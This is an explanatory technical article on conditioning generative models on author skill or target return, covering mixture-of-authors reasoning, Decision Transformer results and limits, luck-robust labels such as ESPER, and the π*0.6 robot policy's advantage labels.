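# Conditioning generative models on author skill or target return

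## What it means to condition a model on skill or success

A generative model learns from recorded behaviour, such as text, computer programs, chess games or robot movements, and produces more behaviour of the same kind. The people and machines that produced the records differ in ability. Public code repositories, for example, contain work by both professional engineers and first-term students, and online chess archives contain games by both masters and beginners. Conditioning on author skill or success means asking the model for the behaviour of a good author, a poor one, or one who reached a stated result.

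Training by imitation does not favor good work over bad. A language model's training score depends on how much probability it gave to the words that came next, including any mistakes. A model that put all its probability on flawless code would score worse than one that produced bugs as often as they appear in the training data. So it isn't obvious which authors' skill level the model's output will match, or how much the user can control this.

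*Conditioning* a model means giving it information that its output distribution then depends on, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The information can be a single word, a number or several pages of text. The model's *effective competence* is how well it performs under one such condition. Its *underlying capability* is the best performance that some prompt, or a small amount of further training, can draw from it. This notion of capability follows *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. By that paper's definition, a model is capable of a task if it can be made to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning with far less data than the original training used, or by any other technique that draws out an existing ability rather than adding a new one.

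An experimenter can measure a model's effective competence directly, but the best performance from any prompt tried so far gives only a lower bound on its underlying capability.

A model's accuracy under an ordinary prompt can be well below what it is capable of. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) discusses an experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were true. A prompt that credited the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the figure to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to below 20%. None of these prompts contained facts about the test questions. The Professor Smith prompt also asked for honesty, so it did not condition on skill alone.

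A model can be conditioned on skill in two ways. An *explicit label* is a marker attached to the training data, such as a player's rating, a final score or the word "correct". The model learns what follows each value from many training examples, and the user sets the value at run time. With *implied skill*, there is no trained label, and the model has to infer the author's level from features of the prompt, such as tidy variable names or a spelling mistake. The sentence "You are an expert programmer" usually counts as implied skill, even though it looks like a label, because nobody put that sentence before the experts' work in the training text.

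### A mixture of authors

If a model has learned its training data perfectly, a single formula gives its behaviour under any condition:

p(output | context) = Σ p(author | context) · p(output | author, context)

The sum runs over all the authors, or kinds of author, in the data. p(author | context) is the probability that this author wrote the context, and p(output | author, context) is the probability that the author would continue with this output. The model's prediction is thus an average over authors, weighted by how likely each is to have written the context.

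Suppose that experts make up 20% of the authors in a collection of code and write a bug in 2% of their functions, while novices make up the other 80% and write a bug in 30% of theirs. Suppose also that each author's bugs occur independently of one another. With no context, the predicted bug rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%.

Now put three clean functions in the prompt. An expert writes three clean functions in a row with probability 0.98³, or about 0.94, and a novice with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. Multiplying each by that group's share of the authors gives 0.188 for experts and 0.274 for novices, so the probability that an expert wrote the prompt is 0.188 / (0.188 + 0.274), about 41%. The predicted bug rate for the next function drops to about 18.6%. The same calculation covers other contexts:

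| Context | Probability that the author is an expert | Predicted bug rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24.4% |
| Three clean functions | 41% | 18.6% |
| Ten clean functions | 88% | 5.4% |
| One buggy function | 1.6% | 29.5% |
| Three buggy functions | under 0.01% | about 30% |
| A reliable label, "expert" | 100% | 2% |

Context shifts the model's output only to the extent that it is evidence about the author. Three clean functions are weak evidence of an expert, since a novice writes three in a row about a third of the time. A bug is much stronger evidence of a novice, because novices write bugs fifteen times as often as experts do. Each clean function multiplies the odds on an expert by only 1.4, so it takes about eight of them to offset one bug. In this example, bad context therefore raises the predicted bug rate quickly, though only from 24.4% to 30%, while good context can lower it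 much further but does so slowly.

The same reasoning applies to a prompt that merely claims skill. A comment such as "written by a senior engineer" lowers the predicted bug rate if such comments appeared mostly above experts' code in the training data. If novices wrote them just as often, the comment has no effect. An explicit label avoids most of this uncertainty, but its effect depends on how accurate the labels are. If one in ten "expert" labels is on a novice's work, asking for an expert yields a bug rate of 4.8% instead of 2%.

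Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the same formula with "concept" in place of "author" to explain how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They proved that the weight concentrates on the right concept as examples accumulate, if each example adds more information about the concept than the prompt's unnatural form takes away. The form is unnatural because a string of unrelated question-and-answer pairs is an unlikely document. A long enough prompt can therefore, in principle, replace a skill label, provided that authors differ enough in what they write.

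### The best author as a ceiling

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on imitation. If every output has a score, a perfect imitator's expected score is a weighted average of the expected scores of the authors it imitates, so it cannot exceed the best author's. In the bug example, no prompt or label can bring the rate below 2%, even a request for a programmer who never makes mistakes, because the data contains no such programmer.

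The proof assumes that every author is equally likely to have written on any given input, but lawyers, for example, write about law more than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test split evenly between the subjects, each scores 60%. If each wrote nine-tenths of the text in their own field, a perfect imitator of the pair scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% on both subjects, well above either author's 60%.

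In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection and show that, with two authors, it requires each to write more on the inputs where they do better. On any single question, the imitator's 84% is still below the better author's 90%, so the ceiling holds for each question, though not over a whole test.

### Control codes, reward commands and inferred authors

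Researchers have used explicit labels to steer large language models since at least *CTRL*, by Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce Research. They trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text and put a "control code" before each training sequence to name its source, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or a particular Reddit forum. For reviews, the user could add a rating. A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. These ratings grade the product rather than the reviewer, but a skill label would work the same way.

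Keskar and colleagues also used the model with Bayes' rule to rank the sources most likely to have produced a given text. That ranking corresponds to the factor p(author | context) in the mixture formula, and for a short prompt it can change with punctuation alone. For "Global warming is a lie", the top-ranked source was a forum for unpopular opinions when the sentence ended in a full stop, and a forum for simple explanations when it did not.

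Two years later Chen and colleagues cited CTRL when they proposed labelling training code by its quality and asking for "high quality" at run time. Later work has used labels mainly to speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training and omitted the domain for the last 10%, so that the finished model would also work without it. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also tested quality scores. With fine-grained scores, a model trained on 60 billion tokens (word fragments) matched a baseline trained on 100 billion, while coarse scores made no noticeable difference. This comparison doesn't show how well a user could steer the model by asking for a high score.

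A separate line of work began in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards. The usual methods learn to predict reward and then pick actions that should bring more of it. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made the reward an input instead. For every pair of moments in a record of past behaviour, a network learns to reproduce the action taken at the earlier moment, given what the agent observed, the time between the two moments and the reward collected in that time. Every stretch of the record, including failures, thus becomes an example of how to get a specific amount of reward in a specific amount of time. A single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such examples.

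At run time the user issues a command in the same format, and it can ask for more than the network has ever achieved. One of Schmidhuber's suggestions is to demand twice the highest total reward so far. The mixture formula doesn't apply to such a command, because no stretch of the record matches it, so the network has to extrapolate. Schmidhuber hoped that it would extrapolate well, and reported that a pilot version beat traditional methods on certain difficult problems. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues tested that version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The Decision Transformer of 2021 used the same idea with a newer kind of network.

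Andreas gives the clearest early statement of the idea of implied skill, treating language models as models of the agents who write text. The paper's toy experiment uses an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small neural network to predict them.

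Although the network was never given an author's name, a linear classifier identified the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first kind of author, it produced that author's propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned both factors of the mixture formula from unlabelled text, and an experimenter could set the author by hand.

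This was a tiny closed world whose authors differed in their beliefs but not in their ability. Andreas adds that real models infer their authors much less cleanly.

### Where the formula stops fitting

The formula describes a perfect learner whose outputs are sampled exactly in proportion to their probability. Real systems differ from this, which can make them either more or less competent than the formula predicts.

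Models learn imperfectly. Xie and colleagues assume an exact fit to the training data, whereas Andreas calls a language model a "smoothed version" of the distribution of text. A model may misidentify the author, or identify the author correctly but be unable to do what the author does. Andreas points out that planning often takes a branching search of no fixed length, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot in general reproduce in one pass. For example, a model can infer from the moves so far that a chess player is strong and still fail to find that player's next move. Conditioning on expertise then produces the model's best attempt at imitating an expert, which may be much worse than what an expert would do.

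Results also depend on temperature, a setting in most systems that controls how outputs are sampled. At temperature 1, the system samples outputs at the probabilities the model gives them. Lower settings favour the most likely output, and at zero the system always picks it. In the bug example, even novices get a function right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are scattered at random, so that the correct version of every function is also the most common, a model at temperature zero writes no bugs, whoever it imitates. Picking the most likely output amounts to a majority vote among the authors, which removes the ceiling.

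Abreu and colleagues tested this with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. At temperature zero, a model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of the queries correctly. At temperature 1, in the same kind of experiment, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own, as the formula predicts. Independent errors are a favorable assumption, because if most novices share the same misconception, the majority answer will be wrong.

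The third departure is further training. The mixture formula describes a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. Developers of AI assistants then train the base model on conversations, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging poor ones, to produce a *post-trained model*. This changes the model's weights, so the shares of experts and novices in the original text no longer determine how it answers by default. Where a base model may answer a plain question as a typical internet author would, a post-trained model's answer is shaped by what the developer rewarded. Asking it for expertise therefore improves the answer less, and getting an incompetent answer is harder. The ceiling argument also doesn't carry over, because a correct answer can be rewarded even if no author in the data gave it.

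Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, nevertheless see a good deal of continuity between the two kinds of model. On their account, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the post-trained model behaves. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it allows a character to differ from the model that produces it. When a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the writer may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better, and the sentence is the same either way. Any test of a language model is a test of some character's answers, so if the character can be less capable than the model, a low score does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

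## Decision Transformer: asking an agent for a chosen score

The Decision Transformer is a game-playing and robot-control agent whose user chooses the score it should aim for. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind Codex, applied Schmidhuber's idea of making reward an input using a transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models. The target score is an explicit label, a number attached to every moment of play in the training data.

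The agent learns offline, meaning it trains only on a fixed collection of recorded episodes. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards collected. The mixture of agents that produced the recordings is called the *behaviour policy*. It may include experts, beginners and programs that press buttons at random.

### From recorded scores to commands

Before training, the experimenter goes through each recorded episode and computes the *return-to-go* at every step, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If an episode brought rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The episode then becomes one long sequence:

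(R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T)

Here R̂ is the return-to-go, s is the state (what the agent observed) and a is the action it took. The transformer reads only the most recent steps, 30 or 50 in the Atari games and 20 in most of the simulated robot tasks.

At each state, the network predicts the recorded agent's next action. For discrete actions such as joystick moves, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that action. For continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Neither loss favours a high score, so the network can learn from failed episodes too, as in Schmidhuber's method.

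At run time the future rewards are unknown, so the user supplies the first return-to-go, called the *target return*. The network outputs an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go. If the user asked for 20 points and the first action earned 1, the next return-to-go is 19. This repeats until the episode ends. An agent that hits its target exactly finishes with a return-to-go of zero, and a negative number means it scored above the target.

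### What the target adds to plain imitation

Asking for a chosen return made a large difference in Key-to-Door, one of the paper's tasks. The agent passes through three rooms. It can pick up a key in the first, has nothing to do in the second, and earns a reward at a door in the third only if it took the key. Chen and colleagues recorded episodes of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of these episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. A network that imitated the same episodes without seeing any returns succeeded 1.6% of the time.

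However, the simpler method of training a network to imitate only the successful episodes did just as well, reaching 95.1%. In this task, asking for success had about the same effect as deleting the failures from the training data.

The results on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot simulations, show when there is something to gain. Averaging the published scores over three simulated walking robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker), on a scale where an expert scores 100, gives:

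| Who produced the recordings | Plain imitation | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One policy of middling skill | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| An agent in training, from its first attempts up to middling skill | 22.9 | 62.0 |
| The middling policy and an expert, half each | 58.7 | 100.8 |

The target made no difference on average with recordings from a single player, but added about 40 points with recordings of mixed quality. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the target's effect, because the imitator used a simpler network, which Chen and colleagues had found to work better for plain imitation. Filtering again came close to the same result, with imitation of the top-scoring tenth of the data averaging 62.5 in the first row and 60.6 in the second.

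Filtering works less well when data are scarce. For Atari, Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the recorded play, or 500,000 steps. In Breakout, on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, imitating the best tenth of the data scored 28.5, imitating all of it scored 138.9, and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5. The network presumably learned things about the game from the poor episodes that it could also use when the user asked for a high score. But Breakout was the most favourable of the four games for the Decision Transformer, and in Qbert imitating all the data scored slightly higher.

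### How closely the score follows the target

An agent that responded only to very high targets would still produce most of these results. To test whether the agent follows targets across the whole range, Chen and colleagues ran it with many targets and recorded the average return it achieved for each. Target and achieved return were highly correlated on every task, and matched almost perfectly in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, a submarine shooting game, they could set targets above the best episode return in the data, which they took as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

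The paper's main benchmark suggests that such extrapolation does not go far. In Seaquest, the target was about five times the highest return in the data. The agent scored 1,129 points, while the plain imitator, which had no target, scored 969 and a professional gamer scores about 42,000. In Qbert, the target was also about five times the maximum, and the agent scored 2,216 to the imitator's 2,464. For HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues set the target at half of expert performance, because this worked better than asking for an expert's score when the data contained relatively low returns. Raising the target therefore stops improving the score at a point that depends on the returns in the data.

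Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, applied a stricter test. They wanted agents that could play at any chosen level, such as video-game opponents matched to beginners as well as to experts. For each task they set seven evenly spaced targets, running from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of the returns in the data, and measured how far the achieved return fell from the target in either direction. They rescaled the results so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest 100. On this scale, an agent that ignored its target and always scored 50 would miss by 28.6 on average. A selection of their results, with their own modified model in the last column:

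| Task | Recordings | Average miss, Decision Transformer | Average miss, Return-Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Agent in training | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Walker | Agent in training | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | Agent in training | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah | One middling policy | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Ant | One middling policy | 37.3 | 26.3 |
| Pong | Agent in training | 20.4 | 10.4 |
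| Seaquest | Agent in training | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | Agent in training | 184.1 | 40.7 |

In several of these tasks, the Decision Transformer missed by more than an agent that paid no attention to the request.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Correlation measures whether the achieved return rises with the target, and it can be perfect even when the agent misses the target by a lot. Suppose an agent scores 60 when asked for 0 and 80 when asked for 100, and its score rises linearly in between. The correlation is 1, but the average miss is 27.6. The tasks and recordings also differed. Chen and colleagues drew their robot curves from recordings of agents in training, and on those recordings Tanaka and colleagues also found small misses for HalfCheetah and Walker. The large misses came mostly from Ant, which Chen and colleagues did not test, and from recordings of a single policy.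 The Pong results are harder to reconcile, because one paper reports a nearly perfect match and the other an average miss of 20.

The agent can miss its target partly because of how the transformer weighs its inputs. The attention weights sum to one, so giving more weight to one input leaves less for the others. In the Ant task, Tanaka and colleagues found that nearly all of the weight went to the states and actions, and very little to the returns-to-go. The agent then behaved much the same whatever score the user asked for, and asking for a lower score did not make it perform worse. For every target they plotted, its return-to-go ended far below zero, meaning that it scored well above the target.

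Their modified model keeps the returns-to-go in a separate sequence. One added component attends only to that sequence, so all of its attention weight falls on the returns-to-go. Another uses the current return-to-go to rescale and shift the network's internal representation of each state and action. Together these cut the average gap between the requested and achieved returns by 44.6% on the robot tasks and by 65.5% on Atari. The new model also scored higher than the original when the aim was to do as well as possible. On Hopper, using the middling policy's recordings, it scored 93.7, compared with 67.6 for the original.

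Results barely improved on the HalfCheetah data from a single middling policy, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to the returns in that data being very tightly clustered. A better architecture can make the network use the target return, but it can't supply examples of returns that rarely occurred.

### Why asking for more can yield less

Even a perfect learner with unlimited data can do badly when the user asks for a high score. The reason follows from what the network learns. In a given state s, the behaviour policy took action a with probability β(a|s). After that action, the rest of the episode brought return R with probability p(R|s,a). The action and the return therefore occurred together with probability β(a|s) · p(R|s,a). A perfect imitator that receives R as its target reproduces the share of each action among the cases that ended in R:

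π(a|s,R) = β(a|s) · p(R|s,a) / p(R|s)

The denominator is the same for every action, so

π(a|s,R) ∝ β(a|s) · p(R|s,a)

This is Bayes' rule, as in the mixture formula, with actions in place of authors. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version with several returns, so a user can set a target for each objective.

The factor p(R|s,a) measures how often an action led to exactly the requested return, but not what returns it led to the rest of the time.

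For example, an agent might choose once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always scores 5. The risky action scores 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so its average score is 2. The recordings contain both actions equally often.

| Target | Weight on safe action | Weight on risky action | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 5 |
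| 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2 |
| None (plain imitation) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

An agent with a target of 10 always takes the risky action, since nobody ever earned 10 any other way. It earns 2 on average, less than it would have earned with no target. More data or a larger network would not change this, even if 99% of the recorded players had chosen the safe action. The highest and lowest targets produce identical behaviour, so a higher target does not reliably make the agent more competent. A target of 7 gives both actions a weight of zero, which leaves the formula undefined, so the data do not determine which action the network chooses.

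The underlying problem is that a return measures the outcome of an episode, not the player's skill, so an unskilled player who gets lucky can get the same label as a skilled one.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a slightly harsher example in *You Can't Count on Luck*. One action always gives a reward of 1, and two others are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles sometimes gives 1 too, so a perfect imitator with a target of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time. Its average reward is −0.17, although the first action would have guaranteed 1. In their experiment, a trained Decision Transformer averaged at most −0.02, whatever the target.

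Conditioning can help even when luck affects the outcome. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe a case that can be illustrated with round numbers. A good action wins 90% of the time, but recorded players chose it only 10% of the time. A bad action wins 10% of the time, and players chose it 90% of the time. With a win as the target, each action gets a weight of 0.09, so the agent chooses each half the time and wins half its games. Plain imitation would win 18%, and the best policy would win 90%. Conditioning on a win therefore improves the agent a good deal but leaves it well short of what the data could support, and a higher target isn't available because the only other outcome is a loss.

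### When the agent delivers what the user asks for

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the requested score. The bound assumes unlimited data, a network that fits the data perfectly, and three other conditions.

1. *Coverage.* From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes achieved exactly the target return.
2. *Near-determinism.* In any state, an action leads to one particular reward and next state, except with a probability of at most ε.
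3. *Consistency.* The target falls by the reward received at each step, which the Decision Transformer's loop ensures.

If an episode has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then

target return − expected return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero, and the agent achieves the return the user asked for, provided the data contain it. If the target is also the best possible return, the agent is optimal.

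The guarantee weakens quickly when transitions are partly random. Suppose episodes last 10 steps, the highest possible return is 10, and one recorded episode in ten achieved the target. If one transition in a thousand departs from the rule, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If one in a hundred does, the bound rises to 12, which exceeds the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. The bound is equally uninformative if one transition in a thousand departs from the rule but only one episode in a hundred reached the target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with examples that the bound is tight up to constant factors, so a better proof could not improve it much.

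Most standard benchmarks come close to satisfying the second condition. Paster and colleagues note that the Atari games and the simulated robots are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem luck causes. They expect more trouble in tasks such as driving or conversation.

Coverage can fail even in a deterministic task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a small one in which recorded players make the right move only one time in ten, and must make it many times in a row to earn a high return. The agent prefers the better route only if the target exceeds H/2, where H is the number of steps, and the data needs around 10^(H/2) episodes to include such a return. With 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes. Conventional reinforcement learning doesn't need that many, because it can learn from individual steps without seeing a whole successful episode.

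They also found the effect in a simulation where a point moved around a plane with a goal region in the middle. The recordings were random walks that drifted towards the top right. When the reward decreased gradually with distance from the goal, return-conditioned agents did well. Then they surrounded the goal with a ring of penalties. A random walk that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than it gained inside, so the data contained almost no positive returns, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to earn one.

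### Why two mediocre episodes don't make a good one

Conventional methods can also combine parts of different episodes, which researchers call *stitching*. Suppose that a task has two legs and that the data contain two episodes, both of which pass through the same midpoint:

| Episode | First leg | Second leg | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good route, 5 points | Bad route, 0 points | 5 |
| B | Bad route, 0 points | Good route, 5 points | 5 |

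Taking the good route twice would earn 10. Most conventional methods are based on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. The best continuation from the midpoint is worth 5, so the good first leg is worth 5 + 5 = 10, and the agent takes it.

A return-conditioned agent with a target of 5 is equally likely to start with the good or the bad first leg. If it takes the good first leg, it earns 5 points and the loop lowers the target to 0. In the recorded episodes, only the bad second leg earns 0 from the midpoint, so the agent takes it. If it starts with the bad leg, the target stays at 5 and the agent takes the good second leg. It scores exactly 5 in both cases, as the theorem guarantees. With a target of 10, the formula is undefined at the start because neither episode returned 10.

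Resetting the target to 5 at the midpoint gets around this for a network that takes only the current state and the target as input. It doesn't work for a Decision Transformer, which also takes the earlier steps as input, because in its training data the good first leg is always followed by the bad second one.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the moving point to test whether a trained network might still generalise helpfully. In the easier version, some recorded episodes started where the agent would start and moved upwards, and others started elsewhere and went on to the goal. A simple return-conditioned network that saw only the current state did almost as well as conventional methods. It followed the most common behaviour until it reached a place from which the data led to the goal, rather than planning a combined route. The Decision Transformer failed completely. When the experimenters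 added episodes that led from the start in a wrong direction, the simpler network failed too.

Chen and colleagues had also reported some stitching. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 nodes and asked it for short paths to a goal. Of the paths it generated, 15.8% were new combinations of recorded segments. This setting made stitching much easier. A random walk leaves a node in any direction, however it arrived, so the history is not misleading. The model also set a new, optimistic return at every node, whereas the usual loop subtracts each reward from a fixed total.

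### Better labels and better targets

Paster and colleagues dealt with luck by changing what the label measures. They proved that an agent of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if the goal is independent of the environment's chance events. This means that learning that an episode reached the goal must not change the probability of any next state, given the states and actions before it. Choosing to gamble meets this condition, but winning 10 on the gamble does not, because knowing that the player won tells us how the gamble came out.

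Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. It trains the cluster labels to help one network predict the player's actions, and penalises them if they help another network predict what the environment will do next. A label that reveals which gambles succeeded would incur this penalty. Each episode's return is then replaced with the average for its cluster, and a Decision Transformer trains on these averages. In the example with the safe and the risky action, every safe episode is assigned a return of 5 and every risky one a return of 2, so no episode has a return of 10 any more. A request for 5 now selects the safe action, and a request for 2 selects the risky one.

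Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, which deals new tiles at random. The ordinary Decision Transformer won at most about 57% of its games, and increasing the data twentyfold, to five million frames, made no difference. ESPER won up to 81%, and users could set its win rate anywhere between about 30% and 80% by changing the target. In Connect Four, against an opponent with a random weakness, users could make it win or lose almost at will. These are among the clearest cases in which a request can lower an agent's competence as dependably as raise it. The method needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and Paster and colleagues warn that its adversarial training is sensitive to settings and can produce different clusters from one run to the next.

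Another line of work keeps the ordinary return and improves the choice of target. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model on 41 Atari games, using recordings of agents at every stage from beginner to expert. A person would have to find a sensible target for each game by hand, so they had the model predict the return as well. At every step, the program samples a target with probability proportional to

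p(R | play so far) · exp(κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

The first factor is the model's own prediction, and the second gives more weight to high returns. With the paper's values (κ = 10 and returns between −20 and 100), a return 60 points higher than another gets about 148 times the weight. The program therefore picks the higher return unless the model assigns it less than about 1/148 of the lower return's probability. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting targets as high but plausible.

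With these targets, the model reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games, while the recorded play averaged 101%. It beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. In several games, its three best attempts beat the best recorded episode. Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary from run to run.

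Their rule doesn't account for luck. An agent using it to choose between the safe and risky actions, with the same κ and limits of 0 and 10, would set a target of 10 about 97% of the time and so would nearly always take the risky action. The rule works on Atari because chance plays little part in those games.

Lee and colleagues also used the same formula and range of returns for every game, even those with no recorded episode that reached the top of the range. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found games in which the program could choose targets between 60 and 100 although no recorded episode had scored that much. For each game, they replaced the exponential tilt with the fraction of episodes at each return that came from the last tenth of the recorded agent's training, when the agent was presumably at its best. When the model's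 predicted returns differed from those in the data, they also shifted the prediction towards the data.

Without changing the trained model, they raised its score across 39 games from 1.35 to 1.73 times the human level, a 28% gain, solely by asking for different returns. Scores rose by more than 10% in 14 games but fell by more than 10% in four, including Frostbite, where the score fell by more than half. Even so, the model could clearly do better than its original score, often when asked for a lower return.

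Joining the halves of two episodes takes labels that include information from outside the episode, not just better targets. The Q-learning Decision Transformer, an earlier method that Tatematsu and Wachi mention, uses dynamic programming to relabel the returns before training. In the two-leg example, the start of episode A would be labelled 10, because in the data 5 more points were available from the midpoint. A related approach, used in the robot policy π*0.6, labels each action with its *advantage*, meaning how much better it was than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation.

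## π*0.6: a robot policy trained on labels of good and bad actions

π*0.6 is a model that controls a two-armed robot, which it can make fold laundry, brew espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced it in November 2025, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe it in a paper of the same name. It takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written command, and outputs movements. Its training method, RECAP (short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), puts an explicit label on each action instead of a score on each episode. At run time, the user asks for good actions.

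### Labelling actions by their advantage

An action's advantage is the difference in expected return between taking that action and behaving as usual. To show why this is useful, Physical Intelligence's announcement (2025) gives the example of a robot that can't fit a portafilter (the coffee holder with a handle) into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle much earlier. A low score for the whole episode would count against every action in it, but only the bad grasp should have a low advantage.

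Advantage labels also let an agent combine parts of different episodes. In the earlier two-leg example, the average return is 5 from the start and 2.5 from the midpoint, so each good leg has an advantage of +2.5 and each bad leg −2.5. An agent conditioned only on its current state and a positive advantage takes the good route on both legs and earns 10, which neither recorded episode did.

RECAP works in rounds:

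1. *Collect data.* The robot attempts the task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.
2. *Train a value function.* A second, smaller network learns to predict the return from the current images and the command. Each step costs one point and a failed episode costs a large penalty, so in a successful episode the return is minus the number of steps still needed.
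3. *Label the actions.* The program compares the network's prediction with its prediction 50 steps later. If the first is 400 steps to go and the second is 330, the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, an advantage of +20. If the second is 380, the advantage is −30. Actions above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
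4. *Train the policy.* The model learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. The program leaves the label out 30% of the time, so the model also learns to act without one.
5. *Run the policy* with the label set to positive, and return to the first step.

Before the first round, Amin and colleagues applied the second, third and fourth steps to tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many robots. They then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of the target task, all labelled positive. In each later round, they started again from the pre-trained model and trained it on all the data collected for that task so far.

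The labels are estimates, and luck can still affect them. A risky action that succeeds by luck within the 50 steps can get a positive label. Luck later in the episode doesn't affect the label, because the value function's prediction replaces the actual outcome after those steps.

### Two ways to strengthen the label

With β(a|o) for the behaviour policy's probability of action a given the observation and command o, the improved policy is

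π(a|o) ∝ β(a|o) · [β(a|good, o) / β(a|o)]^w

By Bayes' rule, the fraction in brackets is proportional to how often the action earned a positive label. The exponent w is the *guidance weight*. At w = 1 the formula reduces to β(a|good, o), the model's output when the user sets the label to positive. Larger weights more strongly favour the actions that most often earned a positive label.

Suppose 20% of the recorded actions in some situation are careful grasps and the other 80% are hasty ones. The careful grasps get a positive label 90% of the time, and the hasty ones 30% of the time. A stricter threshold might reduce those rates to 40% and 2%.

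| Setting | Share of careful grasps |
|---|---|
| No label | 20% |
| Positive label, w = 1 | 43% |
| Positive label, w = 2 | 69% |
| Positive label, w = 3 | 87% |
| Positive label, w = 1, stricter threshold | 83% |

The formula comes from Frans, Park and colleagues' *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025). They proved that such a policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy if a higher advantage never makes a positive label less likely. They also note that the weight should have no effect if an action always gets the same label, since raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing. In practice, larger weights still improved their policies up to a point, after which performance broke down.

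Guidance needs no retraining. The model generates a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. At each step, the program computes one adjustment with the label and one without, and multiplies the difference by w.

Amin and colleagues still relied mainly on the threshold. They found that high guidance weights pushed movements towards the edge of what the model had learned and could make the robot too aggressive. Guidance also had no effect on the part of the model that outputs actions as discrete tokens. They tested with w = 1 by default and used weights of about 1.5 to 2.5 where these helped.

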